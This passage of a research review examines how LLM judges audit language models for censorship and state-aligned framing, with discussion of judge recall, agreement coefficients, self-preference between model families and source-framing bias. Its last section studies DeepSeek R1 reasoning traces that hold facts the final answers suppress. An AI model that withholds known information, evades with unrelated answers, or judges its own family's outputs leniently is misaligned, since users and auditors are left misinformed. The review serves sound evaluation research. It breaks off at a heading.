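One likely reason is that a model must recognise the subject of a photograph before it can distort the facts about it. A model may not recognise Agnes Chow in a photograph, but a question that names her removes that obstacle. The silhouette results also suggest that recognition matters. The outline of a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike still drew state-aligned framing in 9 of 54 answers, while outlines of a cat and a child drew none.

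### Less refusal and more framing in newer Qwen models

The four Qwen models come from a single company and cover about 15 months:

| Model | Release | State-aligned framing | Refusal | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 |

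Framing rose nearly sevenfold with Opus as the judge and more than fivefold with GPT-5.5. Refusal fell by about half overall, although the newest model refused more often than the one before it. The framing also became more open, as the share of Opus-flagged answers containing endorsement rose from 47 to 75 percent.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a move from visible to invisible censorship. A change in Alibaba's post-training could explain the shift, but so could differences in model size or the last model's new architecture. Newer models may also recognise more of the photographs, which would give them more subjects to frame. Comparing the generations only on the questions that named the subject would reduce that problem. The researchers acknowledge that with four models, even a perfectly steady trend cannot reach conventional statistical significance.

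Larger models still refuse some prompts. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), tested Alibaba's flagship Qwen3 VL through a US host. The model answered 98 percent of prompts in English, but only 80 percent of those with sensitive images in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. Almost all the failures were explicit refusals. ASPI asked for the likely context and meaning of each image, which are harder to give without touching on politics than a plain description.

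An auditor who relied on keywords would misread the Qwen series. Yang and colleagues searched the models' answers for refusal keywords and found 73 percent of the refusals but only 4.6 percent of the state-aligned framing. Combining three detectors based on wording and length still found only about 15 percent of the framing. An auditor who counted only refusals, as Pan and Xu did with keywords, would conclude that the newest Qwen is about half as censored as the oldest.

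Keywords can work better if the auditor chooses them by subject. ASPI counted keywords in answers about Tiananmen photographs. The Chinese-developed models avoided terms such as "crackdown" and "reform", and three of the four used terms such as "order" and "unity". Anyone can repeat such a count without a judge model, but the count is the same whether an answer endorses the phrase "vocational training" or quotes it to dispute it.

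### How much the judges missed

The three human experts, all native Chinese speakers, labelled 200 answers from all nine models, all four tasks and both languages. An answer counted as state-aligned if at least two of the experts said so, and 41 answers met that standard.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flagged | 21 | 20 |
| Flagged by the judge and most experts | 18 | 19 |
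| Flagged by most experts but missed by the judge | 23 | 22 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Opus agreed with the experts' majority on 174 of the 200 answers, or 87 percent. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 159, or 79.5 percent. Most answers contain no framing, so overall agreement is a weak measure of how well a judge detects it.

The errors also distort the headline rate. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the share of answers a judge flags has two parts:

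*share flagged = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)*

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags. An auditor can estimate both error rates from a set of human-labelled answers and use them to solve for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. In the sample, Opus flagged 3 of the 159 answers that a majority of the experts had cleared, a false-alarm rate of 1.9 percent. The correction raises Opus's 10.9 percent to about 21 percent and GPT-5.5's 13.2 percent to about 27 percent.

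These corrections are rough. Opus's recall estimate comes from only 41 answers, and its standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.59. That uncertainty alone would put the true rate anywhere from 16 to 32 percent.

Yang and colleagues call their published rates conservative lower bounds. This is reasonable for the Chinese-developed models, since the missed answers greatly outnumber the false alarms. The claim is less safe where framing is rare. Opus flagged 1.6 percent of the English answers from Pixtral and Llama, which is below its estimated false-alarm rate, so all of those flags could be mistakes.

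### How far the human experts agreed

All of these calculations treat the experts' majority as the truth, but the experts often disagreed with one another about framing. On average, two experts gave the same label 65 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for refusal. Together with the share of answers that the experts flagged, that figure implies the following split:

| Experts who flagged the answer | Answers |
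|---|---|
| All three | 21 |
| Two | 20 |
| One | 85 |
| None | 74 |

The same 200 answers therefore contain 21 state-aligned ones if all three experts must agree, 41 if two are enough and 126 if one is enough. One judge flagged 21 answers and the other flagged 20. The judges may have missed less than their recall suggests and applied a stricter standard, although the totals don't show whether they flagged the same answers that all three experts labeled state-aligned.

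The experts' question was also worded differently from the judges'. The experts' instructions included a rule of thumb, which was to ask whether official state media would need to edit the response. The judges had to identify a strategy and a consistent direction. Suppose a model describes a photograph of a Xinjiang detention camp only as rows of men sitting in a yard. An expert might flag the answer because state media would have nothing to edit, while a judge looking for endorsement, substitution or deflection might find none of them.

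The experts were also not fully independent of the judges. The labelling software highlighted the answers on which Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed, with instructions for the experts to decide these entirely for themselves. This could have affected how carefully they read the other answers.

### What agreement coefficients measure

Yang and colleagues measured agreement among the three experts with Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. They report 0.97 on refusal and 0.39 on framing. Cohen's kappa, the better-known alternative, can give very different values for the same labels.

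Suppose two judges label 1,000 answers. Each flags 50, 25 of which the other also flags. They disagree on the 50 answers that only one of them flags and agree on the other 950 (25 that both flag and 925 that neither flags), so raw agreement is 95 percent.

Much of that would happen by luck. If each judge flagged 5 percent of the answers at random, both would flag an answer 0.25 percent of the time and both would pass it 90.25 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 90.5 percent. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

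*kappa = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.47 here is a fair summary of how well the judges agreed, since each missed half of what the other flagged.

Kappa can mislead when almost every item has the same label. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe three evaluators who classified 57 medical trials by whether the trials assigned treatments to individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials assigned them to individuals. The evaluators agreed 84 percent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.04.

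AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, that estimate is twice the average share flagged times the average share not flagged. AC1 was 0.88 for the medical trials. Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 instead of kappa might always be appropriate.

The two imaginary judges show a problem with that advice. Their chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, which gives an AC1 of about 0.94. It is this high because the judges agree on the 925 answers that neither flagged, but an auditor of censorship mostly cares about the 75 that at least one judge flagged. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, notes that recent language studies with very rare labels have reported AC1 alongside kappa. A censorship audit should also report precision and recall.

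In the Yang study, Opus missed more than half of the framing cases identified by the experts' majority, with a recall of 0.44. Its agreement with that majority was about 0.82 by AC1 and about 0.51 by kappa, so a reader who saw only the AC1 would not suspect that it missed so many.

The experts' agreement on framing looks poor whichever coefficient is used. Their kappa is 0.32 on framing, compared with 0.72 on refusal. Low agreement may be common for this kind of label. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports an AC1 of 0.56 among five people who labelled 30 answers for historical revisionism. Agreement between the judges' majority vote and the human majority was higher, at 0.72, and the study concluded that the judges were a reliable substitute for people. But a majority vote is easier to match than a single person's labels, because it averages out individual differences. The coefficient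 also doesn't show whether the judges' errors were mostly missed cases or false alarms.

Two judges that agree with each other can still miss the same things. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) had human annotators and two groups of language-model judges decide which sets of texts expressed a disinformation narrative. The two groups of judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.83, but with the human majority at only 0.53 to 0.64. In one test, the judges unanimously flagged only 12 of the 76 candidates that people had flagged as relevant narratives that matched nothing on an existing list. Opus and GPT-5.5 have similarly low recall, so a result that holds under both could still reflect something they both miss. Both come from US companies, and a Chinese-built judge might miss different answers.

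### When missed answers cancel out

Yang and colleagues argue that the answers a judge misses affect comparisons between groups less than they affect each group's rate. Suppose 30 percent of one group's answers and 15 percent of another's are truly state-aligned, a ratio of 2. If the judge has a recall of 0.5 for both groups and no false alarms, it flags 15 and 7.5 percent, which halves both rates but leaves the ratio at 2.

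The researchers make this argument for odds ratios, their main measure. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. The cancellation is only approximate for odds ratios. In the same example, the true odds ratio is 2.43 and the observed one is 2.18. The two get closer as framing becomes rarer.

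Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) simulated studies in which a test missed some infections. When the test missed the same share among vaccinated and unvaccinated people and gave no false positives, the typical odds ratio was 1 to 3 percent too high. When the false-positive rate was 1 percent, the odds ratio was 8 to 38 percent off, always toward no difference between the groups. Opus's estimated false-positive rate is nearly 2 percent.

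Equal recall across groups matters just as much. Suppose 30 percent of the first group's responses and 15 percent of the second's contain propaganda, a ratio of 2. If the judge's recall is 0.5 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, it flags 15 percent and 4.5 percent, a ratio of 3.3. Unequal recall can also hide a real difference or reverse it.

Recall may not have been equal throughout this audit. Opus flagged 36.5 percent of the answers to questions without a picture. If its recall there was also 0.44, about 82 percent of those answers would have been state-aligned, which seems too high. Opus probably found more of the framing in these answers than in descriptions of photographs. If so, the published difference between the tasks is larger than the real one.

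The rise across Qwen generations could be exaggerated in the same way. The newer models write longer answers with more open endorsement, which may make their propaganda easier for a judge to notice. If recall was 0.3 for the oldest model and 0.6 for the newest, the true rates would be about 16 and 55 percent, a threefold rise instead of a sevenfold one. The rise would disappear only if recall were about seven times higher for the newest model than for the oldest, which is hard to believe.

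The language effect has stronger support, because both judges found it in every model. Its size is still uncertain. Opus was 2.7 times as likely to flag an answer when the question was in Chinese, and GPT-5.5 was 2.0 times as likely.

### The gap between Chinese-developed and other models

For the comparison by origin, Yang and colleagues report in an appendix how many answers each judge missed in each group, and for Opus the shares are far apart:

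| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed models, share flagged | 12.9% | 14.4% |
| Non-Chinese models, share flagged | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Ratio | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Missed answers from Chinese-developed models | 17 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| Missed answers from non-Chinese models | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The judges nearly agree about the Chinese-developed models, but Opus flagged less than half as many answers from Pixtral and Llama as GPT-5.5 did. This doubles the ratio between the two groups, from 1.6 under GPT-5.5 to 3.2 under Opus. In the human-labelled sample, Opus missed every state-aligned answer from Pixtral and Llama and about half of those from the Chinese-developed models. GPT-5.5 missed about half in both groups. The experts' labels also give a ratio of 1.6, so Yang and colleagues treat Opus's figure as an upper bound and report a range of 1.6 to 3.2.

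Opus was probably not influenced by names like "Qwen" or "Llama", since the judges' listed inputs do not include the name of the model that wrote an answer. It may have missed more in the non-Chinese models' answers because their framing was milder. The choice of judge also affected the results of a second test, in which the researchers replaced the request for a description with "What is happening in this image?" The non-Chinese models' rate stayed about the same under Opus, at 2.5 percent, but rose from 8.4 to 10.7 percent under GPT-5.5.

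These results depend on only six answers, all of which Opus missed. The difference between its miss rates on the Chinese-developed and non-Chinese models is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but p would have been about 0.19 if Opus had caught one of the six. Missing all six is compatible with a true recall as high as 0.46 on the non-Chinese models, close to the 0.51 that Opus achieved on the Chinese-developed ones. That recall is above zero unless all of the roughly 190 answers Opus flagged from Pixtral and Llama were false alarms. The experts' ratio is just as sensitive to a single answer. It would have been about 1.4 with one more flagged answer from the non-Chinese models, and about 1.9 with one fewer.

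The comparison is also limited because it includes only two non-Chinese models, too few for any test that treats each model as one observation to reach the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Both were released in September 2024. Qwen2-VL, released a month earlier, had a framing rate of 4.8 percent, barely above their average of 4.0 percent. Much of the gap comes from Chinese-developed models released in 2025, and the audit included no non-Chinese models from that year.

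A larger human check could settle the question about recall. An auditor would need roughly 90 truly state-aligned answers from each group to reliably tell a recall of 0.5 from one of 0.3. The sample of 200 contained six such answers from the non-Chinese models, so a sample with the same mix would need about 3,000 answers. The sample could be much smaller if most of it came from the non-Chinese models.

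## Do judges from different developers label the same answers differently?

Judges from different developers do label the same answers differently, but in the little direct evidence available, they differ more in how strict they are than in which models they find most slanted. Two studies had an American judge and a Chinese-developed judge assess the same answers. Neither study asked the judges to label evasion or state-aligned framing, so it is still unknown whether they would agree about censorship itself. The photograph audit can't answer this question because both of its judges are American.

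### An American and a Chinese judge on the same answers

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked models to agree or disagree with statements about seven US–China disputes. One statement was that a US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The researchers scored every reply from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US).

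A simple program could score 92 percent of the 19,712 replies, because in those the models had picked one of four fixed options. The other 1,505 were free text and needed a judge. GPT-4o-mini scored them, and then a Chinese-developed model, which the paper does not name, scored them again. The two judges gave the same score 97.9 percent of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.886. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing +2 with −2 counts 16 times as much as confusing +2 with +1.

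Much of this agreement was probably easy to reach. The four options had no midpoint, so free-text replies that were neutral, refused to take a side or made no sense scored 0. ByteDance's Seed model took no side in about 1,030 of its replies (57.7 percent). If most of those were free text, roughly two-thirds of the judges' task was to recognise that Seed had declined to choose.

A human labelled 150 replies, picked to over-represent cases where the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini matched the human's label on 82.7 percent of them and put the reply on the opposite side from the human in 4.7 percent. But the two judges had disagreed on only about 32 of the 1,505 replies, so they had agreed on at least 118 of the 150 that the human labelled.

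In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave their judges much more to read. They wrote 61 scenarios of international crimes, such as the bombing of an apartment block, and had seven open-weight models analyse each one twice, swapping the attacking and attacked countries the second time. An even-handed model should give the same analysis both times. The judge scored the inconsistency between the two answers from 0 to 15, based on properties such as loaded wording and the assignment of blame.

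Some scenarios involved countries in a real dispute, such as China and Taiwan. The controls involved invented countries or peaceful neighbours. The table shows how much more uneven each model was on the disputes than on the controls, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5 and by GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

| Model | Developed in | Gap, Claude as judge | Gap, GLM as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
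| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | France | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | United States | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 0.49 | 0.51 |

GLM scored every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did on the disputes, but its scores on the controls were higher by a similar amount, so most of the difference cancels in the gap between disputes and controls. Under both judges, the average gap is about one point larger for the Chinese-developed models than for the others. If GLM had scored other Chinese models leniently, that difference should have been smaller under GLM. The two judges also reached the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons.

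The absolute scores are less reliable. Two human annotators scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores, and on average their scores fell between Claude's and GLM's. Half the pairs were drawn at random, and on these both judges agreed fairly well with the humans, with weighted kappas of 0.69 for Claude and 0.66 for GLM, compared with 0.81 between the two humans. The other half were the pairs on which the judges disagreed most. On these, Claude's agreement with the humans fell to 0.24, but the humans still agreed with each other at 0.67. People could therefore score the disputed pairs fairly consistently, and at least one judge was often wrong about them.

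Abboud and colleagues also tested whether the judges reacted to the countries' names. They replaced the names with "Country X" and "Country Y" and removed capital cities, leaders and other clues. Claude's scores fell by 0.25 points on the disputes and 0.05 on the invented countries, both small drops on a 15-point scale.

Hiding the names had more effect on which country Claude thought a model had favoured. In the four disputes involving China, Claude named China as the favoured side in about 47 of 128 cases (37 percent) when it could see the names and 56 of 107 (52 percent) when it could not, as calculated from the published shares. These samples are small, and Abboud and colleagues warn that masking also removes knowledge a judge may legitimately use. Still, if the names influenced Claude, they made it less likely to find favouritism towards China, the opposite of what a critic of American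 judges would predict.

*Poli-Bias* measures consistency, though, and a censored model can be consistent. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest score on the disputes partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. The study also tested models only in English, where censorship is usually milder.

### Why agreement on stance is not enough

Suppose a model answers the statement about defending Taiwan with "The Taiwan question is complex and has a long history. All parties should cherish peace." One judge might call this balanced, another might call it an evasion, and a third might call it state-aligned framing because "the Taiwan question" is Beijing's own term. All three would score it 0 on Guey and colleagues' scale, so their scores would match even though they disagreed about whether the answer was censored. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that their scale gives principled balance and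 refusal the same score.

As in the photograph audit, human raters can agree on one label and not on another. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a human review of 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. Kappa was 1.0 for refusal, 0.79 for propaganda, 0.54 for wrong facts and only 0.40 for evasion. AI judges in the same study also disagreed about evasion. A high kappa on refusal or stance doesn't show that a judge's evasion labels are reliable, so an auditor has to check each label separately.

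### When the judge and the model share a developer

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Most of the team worked at Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei. The study used OpenAI models in almost every step. o3-mini turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names or dates and translated them, o3-mini-high answered them alongside DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

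| Language of the question | DeepSeek-R1 answers flagged as propaganda, of 1,200 | o3-mini-high answers flagged, of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 82 | 58 |
| Traditional Chinese | 29 | 19 |
| English | 1 | 2 |

DeepSeek-R1 may actually have produced more propaganda, or GPT-4o may have labelled answers from its own developer's model more leniently. Results from a single judge can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference between the languages is less likely to come from such a bias, which would probably apply in all of them.

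Only the human check could separate the two explanations, and it was small. One annotator reviewed 60 answers from each model. The paper says that GPT-4o had flagged half of each sample, but its published precision, recall and accuracy only fit 15 flagged answers per model:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-4o and the human | 12 | 13 |
| Flagged by GPT-4o only | 3 | 2 |
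| Flagged by the human only | 1 | 0 |
| Flagged by neither | 44 | 45 |

These figures show no sign of leniency towards o3-mini-high, but they don't rule it out. Finding no missed propaganda among 45 unflagged answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. At 6 percent, the full set would contain more than 200 missed answers, compared with the 79 of o3-mini-high's answers that GPT-4o flagged.

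The check also probably overstates GPT-4o's recall, which the paper reports as 0.92 for DeepSeek-R1. Flagged answers made up a quarter of the human-labeled sample but only 3 percent of all R1's answers. If one in 45 unflagged answers should have been flagged, as in the sample, the judge missed about 78 answers overall and correctly flagged about 90, for a recall of roughly 0.54. That estimate depends on a single missed answer, but it is close to the recall of about 0.45 in the photograph audit. Yang and colleagues cite the Taiwanese study's kappas of 0.81 to 0.91 as an example of rigorous judge validation, but those kappas come from the same unrepresentative sample.

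A small informal test on 250 questions had a similar weakness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions and judged the answers of five models. It rated gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, as the least biased, just ahead of a model from the French company Mistral. The person who ran the test named the relationship between the two OpenAI models as a likely cause and used Mistral's model as the baseline instead. This keeps a model related to the judge out of the comparison, but it doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b benefited from favouritism or gave the least slanted answers.

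### Separating favouritism from better answers

To tell these apart, several judges have to assess the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese-developed Qwen and Yi. A model from each family answered 194 general prompts, and a larger model from each family judged every pairing of the answers.

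The Qwen judge backed Qwen's answers in 62 percent of comparisons, with ties counted as half, and the other families' answers in 46 percent on average. This 16-point difference overstates the judge's favouritism, because the three other judges also preferred Qwen's answers, backing them 54.4 percent of the time. Comparing the judges on the same answers is fairer and puts the favouritism at 7.6 points. The rest of the difference arose because Qwen's answers were better.

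Yi's judge had the opposite problem. It appeared neutral because it backed Yi's answers about as often as other families' answers, 49.7 percent of the time. But the other judges backed Yi's answers only 42.1 percent of the time, so the Yi judge again favoured its own family by 7.6 points, which the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden. Across the four families, this favouritism ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

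Familiarity may explain part of this. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and controlling for predictability reduced the measured favouritism by 61 percent. If political text works the same way, a Qwen judge might fail to flag an official slogan because the wording is familiar, and a judge from an American developer might miss the usual phrasing of American newspapers for the same reason. This is conjecture, because the study's prompts were not about censorship.

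Other studies disagree about how common favouritism is. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored their own families higher even after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own texts 1.09 points above other models' texts, and one Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points below. When the researchers compared texts of matched quality, the name shown to the judge affected the scores, but the true author did not. The findings may conflict because Awuni and colleagues made their judges choose between two answers, which can expose a slight preference that separate scores would hide.

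Even the larger estimates of favouritism, 3 to 8 points, could not plausibly account for the biggest gaps, such as the gap of at least 29 points that Aleph Alpha found between Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese-developed models. Favouritism of that size could matter a great deal when the gap is small, as when GPT-4o flags 6.8 percent of one model's answers and 4.8 percent of another's. The comparison is rough, because the estimates measure preference between two general answers, while the gaps are differences in censorship labels.

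### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the text

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models judge political and social texts with and without a named source. For each of 24 subjects, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 statements. All four then rated how far they agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 assessments. One condition gave no source. In the others, the researchers attributed the text to a person, a person of a given nationality, or a language model, often falsely.

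With the source hidden, average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of judge and writer. Agreement here measures how strongly a judge endorsed the statements, so it is not comparable with the 97.9 percent of matching scores in Guey and colleagues' study. On Taiwan's sovereignty, however, DeepSeek's agreement was 92 percent with its own statements, 83 percent with o3-mini's and 56 percent with Grok's. These figures contradict the claim in *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the published study, that agreement exceeded 90 percent on all topics.

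DeepSeek may have objected to the content of Grok's statements, some of which openly supported Taiwanese independence, rather than favoured its own writing. All four judges read the same texts, but a rating of agreement mixes the judge's own opinion with its assessment of the text. An auditor who wants to know whether an answer is propaganda has to ask the judge that directly.

Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered all four judges' ratings. DeepSeek's ratings fell most, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. In one case, it rated a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". The reason given was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

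Hostility to Chinese people does not explain that answer well, because Grok treated an American author similarly. It rated a text in favour of public healthcare 95 percent when the text was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the judges expect people to hold their government's views and penalise texts that don't fit. If so, a label such as "written by DeepSeek" could skew a censorship audit in a direction that is hard to predict. A judge might expect propaganda and find it too readily, or it might treat official language as normal for that source.

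An endorsement can have a similar effect. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two harmless policies, a shared customs platform and a system for reporting cyber incidents, and changed only the policy's foreign supporter. The table shows how many points lower, out of 100, the models scored a policy when China supported it than when the US did.

| Judge | Score only | Score with a short justification |
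|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.4 | 13.3 |

DeepSeek was the exception only when asked for a number alone. When it also had to explain its score, it penalised China about as much as the American models did. Chupilkin ran each combination only ten times, and rating approval of a policy is different from labelling censorship. But many rubrics require a judge to quote evidence or give a reason, and that instruction could affect whether an auditor finds a difference between an American and a Chinese judge.

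### The objection that American judges apply an American standard

Most of the censorship audits with a named judge used an American model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for instance, Claude Opus 4.1 alone scored answers to 30 questions for alignment with the Chinese government. A critic can object that such a judge treats the usual American account of events as neutral and marks any departure from it as bias. The audit would then measure how much a model's answers differ from those of American models, so American models would score well.

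The objection is strongest when facts can't settle how an answer should be labeled. For example, whether an answer gives too much space to the government's reasons for the 1989 crackdown depends on how much space the judge considers fair.

Some evidence weighs against the objection. In the photograph audit, the majority of the Chinese-speaking experts flagged about twice as many answers as either American judge did. Judges applying a uniquely severe American standard should have flagged more than the experts. GLM's results in *Poli-Bias* also show that a Chinese-developed judge can rate Chinese-developed models as the most uneven.

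*Jury Duty* (2026) compared American and Chinese-developed judges with human raters from both countries on culturally ambiguous images. On Chinese images, both groups of judges were closer to the Chinese raters than to the American ones. The Chinese-developed judges were slightly closer, with an average error of 0.88 against the Chinese raters, compared with 1.00 for the American judges. The images explained far more of the variation than the judges' origin did. The two groups of judges might disagree more on political questions.

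Agreement between American and Chinese judges would not fully answer the objection either. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reason independently, because they saw the same test material, or because their training shares a source. For example, a Chinese model trained partly on an American model's outputs may repeat the American model's errors.

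The most direct test would be to have DeepSeek or Qwen label censorship in other models' answers. A limited search found no audit that did this. *Model Audit* includes DeepSeek V3.2 in a panel of six judges, but these judges decide which of two answers is more favourable to a country, not whether either is censored.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) comes closer, though it asked four Chinese-developed models, in Chinese, to label sensitive requests rather than answers. Three of them never refused in 432 attempts each on political subjects. ByteDance's Doubao did, and almost all its refusals were on requests about China with a high potential for collective action. Doubao's raw agreement score therefore leaves out the hardest cases, so the study compared the four models only on requests that all of them had labelled. An auditor who used such a judge would have to report its refusals,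 because the judge could otherwise look accurate by skipping the most censored material.

### A test that could settle the question

A conclusive study would test one answering model and one judge model from each of several Chinese and non-Chinese developers, with every judge labeling every answer. The hypothetical results below show what this could reveal with two developers.

| Share flagged as state-aligned | Qwen's answers | GPT's answers |
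|---|---|---|
| Qwen as judge | 20% | 10% |
| GPT as judge | 32% | 8% |
| Human raters, first possibility | 31% | 8% |
| Human raters, second possibility | 20% | 10% |

Both judges find more state-aligned framing in Qwen's answers, so favouritism alone can't explain the direction of the result. But the gap is 10 points under the Qwen judge and 24 under the GPT judge. Either the Qwen judge misses some of the framing in Qwen's answers, or the GPT judge labels too many of them as state-aligned. The judges' labels can't show which explanation is correct, but human labels can, because they would be close to the GPT judge's labels if the first is true and match the Qwen judge's if the second is.

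Including models from several companies in each country would help separate a judge's bias towards its own developer from a bias shared by models from the same country. If a Qwen judge is lenient towards Qwen but not towards DeepSeek or Kimi, the cause is probably the similarity within model families that Awuni and colleagues measured. If it is equally lenient towards all three, Chinese training data or regulation becomes a more likely cause.

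The judges should not see which model wrote an answer, at least in the main test. The auditor could add true and false model names to a smaller set of answers to measure their effect. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes a similar design, registered in October 2026 before data collection. The design estimates how much a judge favours answers from its own model family under neutral labels, then varies the labels. It uses only harmless subjects, partly because a judge might treat a sensitive topic as a sign of low or high quality.

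Masking is harder in a censorship audit than in *Poli-Bias*. A phrase such as "Taiwan Province" may reveal that an answer came from a Chinese-developed model, but the auditor can't delete it because it is also evidence the judge must assess. One partial solution is to include answers from American models instructed to write in the official style. A judge that reacts to the wording should flag these too.

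The human raters should include fluent Chinese readers from mainland China, Taiwan and elsewhere, and the auditor should publish each group's labels separately, because a single majority vote would hide a split between them. If mainland raters agreed with the Chinese judges and Taiwanese raters with the American ones, the judges would be disagreeing about what counts as propaganda, and better instructions alone would not resolve that. Raters living in mainland China might also hesitate to label official positions as propaganda, so the auditor would need to protect their identities or recruit people who have moved abroad.

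## What do the reasoning traces contain that the final answers leave out?

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. DeepSeek returns R1's trace along with the answer, so an auditor can see what the answer leaves out. In the largest study of these traces, R1 reasoned about every sensitive topic it replied to, but for 11 percent of topics its answer contained none of the topic's words. In a smaller audit, R1's trace included detailed facts about the killings of June 1989 that its usual answer left out. The smaller audit is better evidence that R1 withholds information it has, because a model can name a topic without having any information about it.

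### Comparing the topic, the trace and the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from China Digital Times. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each. In February and March 2025, the researchers sent the topics to R1 in Chinese through DeepSeek's API, with the request "Please comment on this social issue in China". They classed 286 topics as episodic (specific events) and 360 as thematic (broader issues).

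They measured suppression in four steps:

1. A program splits the topic into words, since written Chinese has no spaces.
2. It counts how many of those words appear in the trace.
3. It counts how many appear in the final answer.
4. It divides the second count by the first to give a relevance score.

*relevance score = topic words in the answer / topic words in the trace × 100*

A score of 0 means that the topic appears in R1's trace but none of its words appear in the answer. In Qiu and colleagues' example, R1 reasons about the topic and then gives an answer plainly unrelated to it.

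The invented answers below show how the score works in other cases. The topic is "Hong Kong protests", which is two words in Chinese, and the trace contains both words.

| Invented answer | Topic words used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Hong Kong residents held protests in 2019 against an extradition bill." | Both | 100 |
| "Foreign forces stirred up the protests in Hong Kong." | Both | 100 |
| "Hong Kong enjoys lasting prosperity and stability." | One | 50 |
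| "Society is developing steadily and people's lives keep improving." | Neither | 0 |

The second answer uses state-aligned framing but still gets full marks. The score detects evasion but misses most slant, which probably explains much of the gap between this study's rate and the far higher one Naseh and colleagues reported.

R1 scored 0 on 72 of the 646 topics (11.1 percent). On another 12 (1.9 percent) it returned neither a trace nor an answer. Zero scores were more common for events than for broader issues. Topics about the legal system, politics and history had the most censorship, while those about technology and the environment had none.

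The 12 blocked replies may be weak evidence about R1 itself. For four of them, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter on DeepSeek's servers. The other eight were blank. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found the same kind of filter at Moonshot AI, whose API blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. Kimi complied with these prompts 64 percentage points less often than with harmless ones, and the API's blocks could account for up to 27.5 points of that gap.

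### Which words disappear and which appear

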